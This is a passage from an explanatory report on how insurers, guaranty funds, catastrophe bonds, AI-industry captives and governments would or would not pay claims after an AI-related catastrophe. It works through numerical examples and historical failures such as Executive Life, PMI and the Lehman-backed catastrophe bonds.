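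In the worked example, the insurer had $22.5 billion of assets and owed $25.5 billion, so creditors of equal rank received 88 cents on the dollar. Suppose instead that it owed $2 billion of that to general creditors, who rank below policyholders, and that liquidation cost $1 billion. Policyholders would share $21.5 billion against claims of $23.5 billion, or 91.5 cents on the dollar, and the general creditors would get nothing.

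The receiver couldn't pay all of this at once. After an AI fault, courts might need years to decide how much a software company owed its customers, and until then nobody would know the insurer's total debts. Receivers therefore tend to pay in installments and hold some money back for claims still in dispute.

### What guaranty funds would add

Each US state has separate guaranty funds for life and health insurance and for property and casualty insurance. In 32 states the usual limit on a property or liability claim is $300,000, according to the *2025 Summary of Property and Casualty Insurance Guaranty Fund Statutes* (2025), a guide from the National Conference of Insurance Guaranty Funds (NCIGF). The limit is $1 million in New York and $5 million in Michigan. Nearly every state that covers workers' compensation through its fund pays those claims in full. Illinois, Kansas and Kentucky specifically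 mention cyber insurance in their limits, which range from $300,000 to $500,000.

A small business with a $10 million claim on the example insurer would get $300,000 from the fund in a typical state, and would claim the other $9.7 million from the insurer's remaining assets, which would pay 91.5 cents on the dollar. It would eventually receive about $9.18 million in total. The fund adds only about $25,000 to the $9.15 million the business would have received without it, because the insurer's assets would have covered most of the first $300,000 anyway. But the business would get the $300,000 sooner, and that money might pay for restoring its computers.

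Many larger businesses would get nothing from a fund. More than 30 states reject a policyholder's own claim if its net worth is above a threshold, usually $10 million, $25 million or $50 million. California and New York have no such rule. Some states also let the fund pay people harmed by a wealthy company and then recover the money from that company. NCIGF (2011) told Congress that lawmakers created the system for the average policyholder, and a large company has more ways to check its insurer's finances than a homeowner does.

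Whether a guaranty fund pays also depends on the type of policy. The funds generally exclude policies from surplus lines insurers, which a state allows to sell insurance without a full license there. Businesses often buy unusual cover from these insurers, which are likely to sell much of the first AI cover. Some states, including Arkansas, also exclude credit insurance, mortgage guaranty and financial guaranty, according to NAIC's *Property and Casualty Guaranty Association Laws*. A bank that had insured its data-center loans would therefore have to rely on the insurer's assets. Guaranty funds in almost every state also refuse to pay amounts owed to other insurers, according to NCIGF's *2024 Summary of Property and Casualty Insurance Guaranty Association Acts* (2024), so a casualty insurer would get no help from them if its reinsurer failed.

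A company with liability insurance still owes its victims whatever the insurer and the fund don't pay. If a court ordered a software firm to pay $5 million and the firm received only $4.6 million from them, it would have to pay the remaining $400,000 itself. A firm facing hundreds of such lawsuits could go bankrupt, and its victims would then bear part of the loss.

In the UK, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS) pays 100% of claims on compulsory insurance, such as employers' liability, and on professional indemnity insurance. It pays 90% on most other general insurance, and neither rate has an upper limit. But outside compulsory insurance, it mainly protects individuals and businesses with annual turnover below £1 million, and it doesn't cover reinsurance. A small accounting firm could therefore be better protected than in the US, while a hospital group with a large cyber policy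 would probably have to rely on the failed insurer's assets.

### Levies on the survivors

Most guaranty funds have little money until an insurer fails, then raise it by charging other insurers in the state according to how much business they do. After an AI catastrophe, those insurers would have their own claims to pay, and the shares and bonds they hold might have fallen in value too. The funds are therefore exposed to general wrong-way risk.

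States typically cap these levies at 2% of an insurer's premiums each year. A 2% levy on all $959 billion of property and casualty premiums in 2025 would raise about $19 billion. The real maximum is lower, since the levies don't apply to excluded types of insurance and NCIGF lists a cap of 1% for most insurance in Alabama. Each state also raises money only for its own claims, so a fund in Texas could run short while one in Ohio had plenty.

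Even so, $19 billion is more than the $17 billion that the property and casualty funds paid in total from 1969 to 2006, according to Insurance Journal's *They’re involved with policyholders every day yet too few people know* (2006). A few large commercial insurers accounted for more than half of that $17 billion. Failures are usually rare, with NCIGF recording three multi-state insolvencies in 2025 and one in 2024.

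The funds could probably cope with the failure of the example insurer. If half of its $23.5 billion in policyholder claims were within the limits, the funds would pay about $11.8 billion and eventually recover all but $1 billion from the insurer's assets. But they might have to raise much of the cash before the receiver could sell those assets at a reasonable price. If several such insurers failed at once, the funds would have to borrow or make people wait for payment.

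The levies alone would be unlikely to cause further failures. If casualty insurers had already lost 31% of their surplus, as in the severe combination of claims and falling shares described earlier, a levy of $19 billion would take about 2% of what remained. The cap protects the surviving insurers but may make claimants wait longer.

Life insurers wrote $1.5 trillion of premiums and deposits in 2025, according to the NAIC, so a 2% levy on all of it would raise $30 billion. The actual amount would be lower because some deposits don't count. A speaker at a 1992 Society of Actuaries discussion put the life and health funds' capacity at roughly $3 billion a year. Under an older system, Indiana alone might have needed 40 to 50 years to pay for one failed insurer based there. States responded by having each fund cover its own state's residents, which spread the cost across the country.

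Life funds typically guarantee up to $300,000 of death benefits and $250,000 of an annuity's value. If money is short, their boards can ask a court to reduce these guarantees. *Insurance on Insurers* notes that the boards consist mostly of representatives of the insurers that pay the levies, but argues that the damage to the industry's reputation would discourage them from making cuts. The funds have never failed to pay a covered claim in more than 40 years, according to *How You're Protected* by NOLHGA, the funds' association. By 2011 they had dealt with 80 failures of multistate insurers and 326 smaller failures. This is a good record, but most of the failures since the early 1990s were small, and in that time the funds have not had to deal with several large insurers failing at once.

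### Could AI losses end up with taxpayers?

The journalist David Dayen argued in The American Prospect in August 2026 that guaranty funds could make the public pay for failed AI investments. Private equity firms have bought life insurers and moved customers' money into private loans, including loans to data centers. If enough borrowers default, an insurer fails and the guaranty funds charge its competitors. In 44 states, Dayen reports, those competitors can recover the full amount through tax credits, so state taxpayers bear most of the cost without a vote on a bailout.

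Dayen's argument draws on *Private Credit's State Backstop* (Granato and Drall, 2026), a paper by two legal scholars. They object that levies depend on how much insurance a company sells rather than how much risk it takes, so cautious insurers pay for reckless ones. They estimate that default rates above 15% on private loans could make insurers insolvent. In August, Granato said that insurers typically claim the tax credits over five to ten years, according to The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026).

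Because of that delay, insurers bear part of the cost. Suppose they pay a $10 billion levy and recover $2 billion through credits in each of the next five years. At an interest rate of 5%, the credits are worth about $8.7 billion today, so taxpayers bear 87% of the cost and insurers 13%. If the credits were spread evenly over ten years, insurers would bear about 23%.

KBRA replied that guaranty funds get their money from levies on the industry, not from taxpayers through government spending. It called the funds a last resort and said critics should not describe them as a subsidy for private credit without evidence that insurers are likely to fail. KBRA is right that insurers pay first. But a tax credit leaves a state with less money for schools and roads, just as a direct payment would, so Dayen's argument about who ultimately pays is stronger.

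The funds pay only up to their limits, so a family with a $1 million policy from a failed life insurer would have to claim the $700,000 above the limit from the insurer's remaining assets. Dayen overstates the protection in writing that the funds pay for all of the insurer's liabilities. The private equity owner would lose its stake in the insurer, although it might already have earned large fees. Dayen's argument mainly concerns life insurance and annuities, so it gives a business with an AI liability claim no reason to expect taxpayers to rescue it.

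Granato would prefer funds that collect money in advance, as US deposit insurance does. If such a fund kept its money in short-term government bonds, it could pay claims after a crash without waiting for money from weakened insurers.

### When a temporary fall in prices becomes a permanent loss

A sound bond with a face value of $100 will pay $100 at maturity even if its market price is $80 today. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) argues that insurers are well placed to own private loans because they generally hold their assets to maturity. Insurers earn extra interest for lending money they can't easily get back early. This works as long as the borrower eventually repays and the insurer doesn't need the money before then.

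Liability claims often give an insurer that time, but customers with cyber or property claims need cash within weeks. A temporary fall in asset prices is therefore much more dangerous to an insurer that owes these faster claims.

Suppose the example insurer holds $3 billion of its $30 billion in assets as cash, and the crash reduces its other assets from $27 billion to $19.5 billion. It faces $11 billion of AI claims, and it can pay its $17.5 billion of ordinary liabilities later. Markets eventually recover fully.

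| | Cyber claims due at once | Liability claims due after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Cash available for the claims | $3.0bn | $3.0bn |
| Assets sold during the crash | $8.0bn (worth $11.1bn before it) | None |
| Assets after the recovery and AI claims | $15.9bn | $19.0bn |
| Ordinary liabilities | $17.5bn | $17.5bn |
| Surplus | −$1.6bn | $1.5bn |

The insurer survives the liability claims but not the cyber claims, even though they cost the same. It could pay up to $12.5 billion in claims due after the recovery, but only about $9.9 billion in claims due before it. In the cyber case, the businesses that claimed first are paid in full, and those with ordinary claims share the loss, receiving about 91 cents on the dollar.

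A regulator can prevent this unfairness by freezing or reducing payments early, but then companies hit by the attack don't get the cash they need. A freeze also just delays the loss if the assets will never recover, for example because a data center's tenant has left for good and nobody else wants the building.

Life insurers usually have longer to pay, unless customers can withdraw their savings. Executive Life held about two thirds of its assets in junk bonds, which are high-yielding bonds from riskier companies. In 1991, customers worried about those bonds withdrew so much money that the insurer had to sell them at very low prices. Some annuity holders then received 30% less than their promised income for two and a half years during legal disputes. The junk bond market recovered soon after the sale, but much of the gain went to the investors who had bought the bonds cheaply.

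Executive Life's New York subsidiary shows how long the losses can take to appear. Most of its customers moved to MetLife in 1992 and lost nothing. About 10,000 people who received payments from legal settlements, many of them disabled, stayed with the subsidiary. They kept receiving their money, but in 2012 the subsidiary nearly ran out of assets and about 1,500 of them had their benefits cut.

### How mortgage insurers paid late

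For years after the 2008 crisis, US mortgage insurers paid only part of lenders' claims on defaulted home loans. Falling house prices had led to far more claims than the insurers expected. Guaranty funds generally exclude mortgage insurance, so lenders could collect only what the insurers were able to pay.

PMI, one of the largest mortgage insurers, began settling some obligations early. In late 2009 it paid a lender about $264 million to end part of its cover on pools of mortgages, which improved PMI's capital by $51 million, according to National Mortgage News' *Restructuring of Some Modified Pool Policies Bolsters PMI's Capital*. The lender accepted a discount in return for cash.

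Arizona regulators seized PMI's main insurance company in October 2011, after two months of closer supervision. The company then paid 50% of each claim in cash, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *PMI Mortgage Insurance Seized by Arizona Regulators* (2011). A lender with a $60,000 claim received $30,000 and a right to more if PMI could afford it. PMI later raised the cash share in steps, to about 70% by 2015, and paid the difference on older claims. In hindsight, the lender that took a discount in 2009 may have chosen well.

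Republic Mortgage Insurance Company (RMIC) recovered more fully. It also paid 50% of claims at first, then proposed to pay 60% immediately and the other 40% once it had enough money, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *State Regulators Weigh RMIC Proposal to Increase Partial Payments*. The plan let RMIC defer the remainder until 2021, but it paid off the deferred amounts in 2014.

The delay still cost lenders money. Suppose a lender has a $100,000 claim and receives $60,000 immediately and $40,000 two years later, without interest. If it has to borrow at 8% a year in the meantime, the two payments are worth about $94,000 to it when the claim falls due. That is a modest loss for a bank, but a small company might not find anyone to lend it the missing $40,000.

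An AI insurer might find it harder to recover than RMIC did. Homeowners keep paying for mortgage insurance for years after they take out a loan, so the mortgage insurers still had income after they stopped selling new policies. Businesses usually renew cyber policies every year, and few would renew with a company that was paying 60 cents on the dollar.

### When would a policy be worthless?

Creditors recover almost nothing only if an insurer's debts are many times larger than its remaining assets. With $8 billion of AI claims, the example insurer's assets would have to fall by more than 90% before its creditors got less than 10 cents on the dollar. If its assets fell by only 25%, AI claims would have to exceed $207 billion for creditors to get that little. That is more than twice the direct damage in Trout and colleagues' worst case, and one insurer would have to owe all of it. A portfolio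 of mostly high-grade bonds might lose value in a crash, but few of the borrowers would default completely.

A small company that sold only AI insurance could pay a much smaller share of its claims. Suppose it has $300 million of assets and has sold 1,000 policies of $10 million each to businesses that all use the same model. If a fault in the model led to full claims on 600 of those policies, the insurer would owe $6 billion and could pay 5 cents on the dollar. If reinsurers had agreed to cover 80% of every claim and were still able to pay, customers would receive 85 cents. Reinsurance contracts normally require the reinsurer to pay its full share to the receiver, even when the insurer can't pay its customers in full. Those customers' payouts would therefore depend more on the reinsurers' finances than on the insurer's own investments.

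Policyholders could also receive almost nothing if the insurer had pledged most of its assets to other creditors, or if it had greatly exaggerated its capital, as Chicago's Great Western did. Regulators now audit insurers and restrict what they can pledge, so this is less likely to happen to a large licensed company.

Most insurers that failed this way would probably pay claims late and only in part. Policyholders rank ahead of most other creditors, a diversified insurer keeps much of the value of its assets, and regulators can spread payments over several years while asset prices recover. But a business that can't restore its systems or pay its staff may close within months, so receiving 90% of its claim three years later wouldn't save it.

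## Which arrangements would still pay?

A policy is most likely to pay after an AI catastrophe if the money is already in safe assets outside the AI industry. Cautious insurers and catastrophe bonds can meet this condition. Promises from AI companies mostly can't, because the catastrophe could ruin the companies. A government that is willing to pay can do so without having saved money beforehand, but victims would get the money sooner if it had already passed a compensation law.

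### Safer portfolios

An insurer can protect its customers by keeping more of its money in short-term government debt. A three-month US Treasury bill loses only about 0.25% of its value when yields rise by one percentage point, so it keeps most of its value even if investors don't move into government debt. The insurer could sell it within a day, unless the catastrophe had stopped the payment system.

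Safer assets earn insurers less investment income. Suppose shares earn an average of five percentage points a year more than short-term government bonds, and other bonds earn one point more. If US property and casualty insurers replaced all their bonds, and all their shares in outside companies, with short-term government bonds, they would give up about $43 billion a year, or 4.5% of premiums. If they passed on the whole cost, a business that pays $10,000 for its cover would pay about $450 more. These figures somewhat overstate the cost, because insurers already own some short-term government bonds.

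The example insurer could cover its shortfall with a smaller change. It ends up $3 billion short when $8 billion of AI claims coincide with a 25% fall in its $30 billion of assets. If it moved $12 billion into short government bonds by selling some of everything it owns, it would lose $4.5 billion in the crash instead of $7.5 billion and have just enough to pay everyone. If it gave up 1.5 percentage points of return on that money, the change would cost $180 million a year. Raising an extra $3 billion from shareholders would also cover the shortfall, at about $150 million a year on the earlier estimate.

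Holding government bonds only against the AI policies would not be enough. If the insurer kept $8 billion in them, its other $22 billion would still lose a quarter of its value, leaving the insurer $1 billion short. Creditors would receive 96 cents on the dollar. If the $8 billion were in a trust reserved for AI claims, AI customers would be paid in full, partly at the expense of other creditors, including people with fire claims, who would receive 94 cents on the dollar.

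Life insurers can't easily copy this approach. They owe money decades from now, and if they held their assets in three-month bills, they wouldn't know what interest they would earn in later years.

### Limits on total AI exposure

An insurer can keep its shares and corporate bonds but limit how much it could lose on AI. The limit has to count shares, bonds, private loans and guarantees together, and group them by the company whose money ultimately repays them. A data-center bond would then count toward the insurer's exposure to the tenant whose rent repays it, along with that tenant's own shares and bonds.

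Such a limit would have kept the credit insurer in the earlier example solvent when one technology company abandoned ten data centers. The insurer lost $120 million on each deal, so capping its possible loss on any one tenant at $250 million, a quarter of its surplus, would have limited it to two deals. If it had also refused to own debt that it guaranteed, it would have lost $80 million on each deal and could have made three.

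The ban on owning guaranteed debt is useful but much weaker than the cap, because with the ban alone the insurer could still have guaranteed all ten loans.

The cap depends on information that insurers may not have, such as who rents each building and when they can leave. It also offers little protection against a general fall in share prices.

### Hedges that gain when AI companies fall

An insurer can also buy a contract, such as a put option, that gains value when AI companies lose value. If an AI company's shares cost $100 and the insurer buys the right to sell them at $80, it gains $30 a share when the price drops to $50. A credit default swap does something similar for bonds. The insurer can also profit from a fall by short selling, which means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later, but it could lose heavily if the AI boom continued.

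To close its $3 billion gap, the example insurer would need options that paid $3 billion in a crash. If the chance of a crash were 5% each year, the options would pay out an average of $150 million a year. The seller would charge more than that, because it would have to pay when money was scarce. If it charged $300 million a year, the hedge would cost the insurer an average of $150 million a year after payouts.

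The seller of a put option or swap might be a bank, a hedge fund or another insurer. Berkshire Hathaway sold long-term put options on share indexes before the 2008 crisis and had to record a liability of about $10 billion on them at the end of 2008. Berkshire could afford it, but a seller that had also invested heavily in AI might not be able to. A bank that sold swaps on a technology company while lending to its data centers would lose on both, which is specific wrong-way risk.

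Options traded on an exchange are safer. A clearing house stands between buyer and seller and collects more collateral from the seller as the price moves against the seller. The main remaining risk to the buyer is a price jump too sudden for the seller to provide the collateral in time. But providing collateral daily also weakens the seller's finances, as AIG found in 2008.

A cheaper contract would pay only if an AI catastrophe and a crash happened together. Under the earlier assumptions, a $3 billion contract like this would pay out an average of $18 million a year, instead of $150 million. But the seller would owe money only in the circumstances most likely to ruin it, so the buyer would need the money set aside in advance.

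Some economists recommend the opposite hedge, owning AI shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a sudden leap in AI that makes the economy 50% larger but halves ordinary households' share of it, so their consumption falls by a quarter. Investors pay extra for AI shares because AI companies' dividends more than triple when households become poorer. If the annual chance of such a leap is 1%, AI shares cost about 27 times their dividends and other shares about 13 times. Chen's first draft, from 2025, also treated technology shares as a partial hedge, according to the summary *Prompts-to-Paper*.

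AI agents wrote most of the 2026 version, and Chen warns that one of its later propositions is wrong as stated. Its main idea is still useful to insurers because it describes an AI disaster in which AI companies prosper. If AI put many people out of work, lenders might claim on mortgage insurance while the insurer's AI shares rose sharply. Selling those shares would make the insurer safer if the AI industry collapsed, but more exposed if AI succeeded at workers' expense. Chen doesn't model a fall in the value of AI companies, so the paper doesn't support holding AI shares as protection against a disaster that causes claims and also reduces the value of those shares.

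### How a catastrophe bond holds the money

With a catastrophe bond, investors hand over the money before any disaster happens. The Chicago Fed's *Catastrophe Bonds* (2018) describes one that American Family, a US insurer, arranged in November 2010. A separate company called Mariah Re sold $100 million of bonds and put the cash in a fund that owned US Treasury securities. American Family paid 6.25% a year, or $6.25 million, which went to the investors along with the fund's earnings.

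American Family would start to receive money if the industry's losses from US thunderstorms and tornadoes passed $825 million. If they didn't, investors would get their $100 million back after three years.

The following spring was one of the worst tornado seasons on record. By the end of October 2011, the modelling company AIR Worldwide put the covered losses at $836.6 million, which would have cost investors $11.6 million. In November it reclassified a Kansas storm as one that had hit a city, and the estimate rose to $954.6 million. The investors lost their full $100 million, which went to American Family.

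The investors' money was already in the fund, so American Family didn't have to worry about whether they could still pay. The uncertainty was over how to measure the disaster.

### The four bonds that Lehman Brothers guaranteed

The money in the trust is only as safe as the assets it holds. Before the financial crisis, some catastrophe bond trusts invested investors' cash in riskier securities and relied on a bank to cover any losses through a total return swap. The bank received the income and gains from the securities, and in return it paid a steady rate of interest and promised to make up any fall in their value.

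Lehman Brothers had provided this swap for four bonds: Willow Re ($250 million), Newton Re ($150 million), Ajax Re ($100 million) and Carillon ($84.5 million), according to *Lehman Brothers related catastrophe bonds on credit watch* by Artemis, a news service that covers this market. Insurance Insider ILS calculated that such deals made up about 4% of a $13.5 billion market.

When Lehman failed in September 2008, investors learned that some of the collateral was debt linked to subprime mortgages, as Insurance Times reported. The securities had lost value, and nobody was left to make up the difference. The rating agency A.M. Best downgraded several of the bonds that October because a replacement for Lehman was unlikely, according to Insurance Journal (2008).

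The losses then emerged slowly. Willow Re missed an interest payment, and Artemis' *Ajax Re catastrophe bond likely to default on interest payment* predicted that Ajax Re would do the same within weeks. Carillon kept paying interest for a year but couldn't repay all its principal, as Artemis' *Lehman legacy lives on as Carillon Ltd. fails to pay principal* reported. Newton Re was the last of the four to default, according to Insurance Insider ILS's *Final Lehman-struck bond defaults* (2011).

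In NAIC's *A Comprehensive Overview of the Insurance-Linked Securities Market*, US regulators identified causes besides Lehman's failure. The trusts had put too much money into too few investments, some of which became hard to sell or would mature after the bonds did. Lehman also wasn't required to add collateral as the securities fell in price.

No insured disaster triggered the four bonds, so investors bore the losses. If a large hurricane had struck that autumn, the trust might have held too little money to pay Munich Re, which had arranged Carillon to cover US hurricanes. The collateral had therefore created wrong-way risk in a fully funded arrangement. An AI catastrophe bond would have the same flaw if its trust bought data-center debt.

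Nobody issued a catastrophe bond between September 2008 and January 2009. Investors returned after the market adopted safer collateral, and issuance reached $1.6 billion in the last quarter of 2009, according to the Chicago Fed. Most new trusts bought funds that held only US Treasury securities. Others made short-term loans to securities dealers, backed by good collateral that a third party managed and valued daily. Four deals in 2009 still used total return swaps, but Artemis found none after that.

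### Could investors take on AI risk?

The catastrophe bond market is large enough to start covering AI risk. Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer* shows that investors had $67.6 billion in catastrophe bonds and related securities in late November 2026. Two bonds covering cyberattacks came to market in the last quarter of 2025, including the largest yet from the insurer Beazley (Artemis, 2026). They are the closest precedent for AI. But the entire market is smaller than the $100 billion of direct damage in Trout and colleagues' worst case, and they estimate that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

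Much of the recent interest is in data centers. Claims Journal's *Zurich Sees Data Center Boom Spurring Insurance Securitization* (2026) reports that Zurich's average data-center project has grown from $150 million to $3 billion in five years. A Zurich executive expects that selling some of this risk to investors will become more necessary, but said the market was "not there today". S&P Global's *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* puts the insurable value of the largest sites at $20 billion to $30 billion each. A single bond covering a $30 billion site in full would equal 44% of the existing market. Willard (2026), in *ILS capital can absorb data centre exposures*, reported that speakers at an AM Best webinar thought investors could absorb data-center risks but still had concerns about price and concentration.

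Data-center bonds would do little about the double loss. Artemis expects them to cover mainly earthquakes and hurricanes, which don't give investors a reason to doubt AI's profits. As Claims Journal points out, bond investors would pay for damage to a data center but wouldn't bear the risk that it proved unprofitable.

Arbol, a company that specialises in parametric insurance, has designed cover for government bans on building data centers (Evans, 2026, *Arbol launches parametric insurance for gov-imposed data center construction moratoriums*). Parametric insurance pays when a measurable event happens, so nobody has to add up the customer's losses. A developer with this cover might be able to keep paying its lenders, including insurers, after a government halted construction. But the payout would still depend on the assets of the insurer backing the policy.

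A bond that covered AI catastrophes directly would need a clear trigger. The Chicago Fed found that bonds repaying an insurer's actual losses take two to three years to pay on average, compared with three months for those based on industry losses or physical measurements. An AI bond might pay if a named model provider were unavailable for 72 hours. This trigger would be quick to check, but it wouldn't cover a model that kept running and gave wrong answers. A trigger based on insurers' total AI claims would cover both cases, though people might argue for months about which claims to count.

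Investors like catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes have little to do with share prices. An AI bond would lose that advantage, so they would demand more interest, just as they might for a bond covering a San Francisco earthquake that could also hit technology shares. Trout and colleagues add that AI companies know far more about the danger than investors do, so somebody would still have to pay for a costly assessment of the risk. These problems would mainly make the coverage more expensive or keep the bond from being sold at all. They would not reduce the money in the trust once investors had bought the bond.

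The table compares four ways to close the example insurer's $3 billion gap. The bond's price is based on Mariah Re's 6.25% rate, and all costs are after subtracting average payouts.

| Arrangement | Net cost per year | Where the money is the next day |
|---|---|---|
| $3 billion of extra surplus in short government bonds | $150m | With the insurer |
| $12 billion of existing assets moved into short government bonds | $180m | With the insurer |
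| Options that pay $3 billion in a crash | $150m | With the seller, partly as collateral |
| $3 billion catastrophe bond | $158m | In a trust |

These prices are guesses, and an AI bond would probably cost more than a tornado bond. If the costs were this close, the insurer should care more about who holds the money than about price. Unlike the first two options, the bond usually expires after about three years, and the insurer might not be able to replace it after a crash.

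### Insurance that AI companies provide for themselves

AI companies could cover some of their own risks through captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. Michael Serricchio of the broker Marsh expects "explosive growth" in their use for data centers (Naik, 2026, *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth*). More than 6,000 captives worldwide collect about $240 billion a year in premiums, nearly a fifth more than two years earlier. Captives appeal to companies partly because the premiums and any profit from investing them stay in the group.

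That is also why captives carry specific wrong-way risk. Suppose an AI developer's captive has $500 million in Treasury bills and the developer's promise of another $2 billion. A faulty model leads to $2.5 billion of claims and drives away the developer's customers. If the developer can't keep its promise, victims receive 20 cents on the dollar. If the captive had lent the $500 million back to the developer, they might receive almost nothing.

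A mutual would spread the cost among several developers. Trout and colleagues suggest a not-for-profit insurer jointly owned by the leading AI companies and modelled partly on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which belongs to nuclear power companies. Its members would have good reason to inspect one another and pay for safety research, since each would share the cost of the others' accidents. Trout (2025) goes further in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposing that the law encourage such a specialised insurer and bar captive insurers with a single owner.

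A mutual works well when one member has an accident and the others stay financially sound. It would be much weaker if an accident led governments to restrict every member's models, because its few members would all lose value together. Outside insurers probably couldn't cover the shortfall, since Trout and colleagues expect them to help run the mutual but not to supply most of its money.

US nuclear law has a milder form of the same weakness. Under the Price-Anderson Act, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident, and the nuclear industry covers about the next $13 billion. Reactor owners pay most of their share only after an accident. This is reasonable as long as the other reactors keep running and selling electricity. But after the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down all its reactors by May 2012. A similar shutdown in the US would hurt the companies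 that owed the money.

AI developers could be in a worse position than electricity companies, because much of their value depends on profits that investors expect years from now. Suppose five developers each promise to pay $2 billion after a catastrophe. If the catastrophe leaves three of them unable to pay, victims receive $4 billion instead of $10 billion. Chicago's Great Western had the same problem after the 1871 fire, which ruined the shareholders it depended on for money.

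Paying in advance would largely remove this risk. If five developers each put $200 million a year into a trust that bought only short-term government bonds, the trust would have $10 billion after ten years, plus interest. Even if all five then went bankrupt, the money would still be there, provided their creditors had no claim on it. The trust must not buy the developers' shares, their bonds, or loans made to their data centers.

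The trust would fill slowly, so if a catastrophe came after three years, it would have only about $3 billion. The developers could borrow to fill it at once, or sell a catastrophe bond to cover the gap while it grew. They would resist both, since money in the trust would earn much less than they hope to make by spending it on AI. A promise to pay later would cost them less, but partly because they might never have to keep it.

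Making the whole industry liable for damage that one developer can't afford would have the same difficulty. Trout and colleagues argue that this would encourage companies to police one another. It would also give victims more companies to collect from, but they would all be in the AI industry.

### Governments as the last payer

A government that borrows in its own currency doesn't need to save in advance to pay claims, because it can sell bonds, and its central bank can create money to buy them if investors won't. The US government can therefore pay dollar claims even when share prices have collapsed and private insurers can't raise capital. Its borrowing costs may even fall in a crisis. The $100 billion of direct damage in Trout and colleagues' worst case is about 0.3% of a year's US output.

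In a deep slump, the government would lose tax revenue as well as having to pay claims. If the catastrophe reduced US output by $3 trillion in total, and federal taxes continued to take about 17% of output, revenue would fall by about $500 billion. The government could borrow to cover that too, but if an attack had made goods scarce, the extra spending would push up prices, and victims who were paid in full could buy less with the money.

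Eurozone countries and US states can't create their own money, so investors could refuse to lend to them. This risk affects the state tax credits that help pay for guaranty funds.

Government officials could start sending money within weeks of a catastrophe if a law already set out who would be paid and how. Passing a new law could take too long for a business that needs money to restore its computers. After the September 11 attacks, Congress took more than 14 months to create its terrorism insurance program, which promised to share insurers' losses from future attacks.

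Chen is optimistic about government help in a different kind of AI disaster. If AI made the economy ten times larger but left ordinary households with half their former consumption, a 30% tax on AI's owners could raise those households' consumption to 3.5 times its old level, even if the government wasted more than a quarter of the money. The tax could raise enough because the owners would have become enormously rich, whereas there would be far less to tax after a collapse of the AI industry.

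Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that even a state couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe, so insurance could help only by making one less likely.

### What the government could ask for in return

Trout and colleagues want the US government to cover losses above what insurers and the AI industry could pay, as it does for nuclear accidents under the Price-Anderson Act. That arrangement has earned the government a modest profit so far. In return for covering AI losses, the government could require better security and more openness from developers, and collect premiums to pay for programs that deal with disruption from AI. Officials could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of AI models, which would help them set prices.

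Under Trout's 2024 proposal, the government, not private insurers, would pay for disasters. Developers would pay a fee each time they trained a model above a certain size. Officials would estimate how much harm each type of disaster could do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely it was.

Developers would be tempted to understate the danger, so the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will say. Experts earn a bonus if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if the group predicted that 15% of experts would put the risk at 1% and 30% did, those who gave that answer would earn it. Officials could also ignore a developer's own estimate when they set its fee.

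This might reveal what experts honestly believe, but they could all be wrong, and years without a catastrophe would do little to correct them. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing. The plan would also spend the fees on AI programs such as safety research, which might make a disaster less likely, but the government would still have to borrow to pay victims.

The main objection to any government guarantee is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. Developers might spend less on safety, and insurers might charge too little for AI cover. Trout and colleagues acknowledge evidence that this has happened with terrorism insurance, where the government charges nothing in advance for its guarantee.

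Supporters of a formal government guarantee reply that the moral hazard already exists. No government can convincingly promise to let a vital industry collapse or leave disaster victims without help, so companies can expect a rescue whether or not the law provides for one. A formal guarantee at least lets the government charge for it and set conditions.

This reply is persuasive if the charge depends on how careful each company is. Suppose a safety measure costs a developer $50 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.9%. The measure saves society $100 million a year on average. But a developer worth $20 billion can lose no more than that, so the measure saves it only $20 million a year and it has no financial reason to adopt it. If the developer paid an annual fee equal to the average damage, the measure would lower that fee by $100 million and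 leave the developer $50 million ahead.

A flat fee would give the developer no such incentive. Trout notes that the government based its nuclear fees on a plant's maximum power, so owners paid the same however carefully they ran it. An AI fee based only on model size would have a similar flaw.

A guarantee could also make insurers careless about their investments. If the government paid all AI losses above $10 billion, an insurer might buy more data-center bonds, knowing that it would never have to pay the largest claims. It could then be unable to pay its share of the first $10 billion. The government could prevent this by requiring insurers to back that share with short government bonds or money held in trust.
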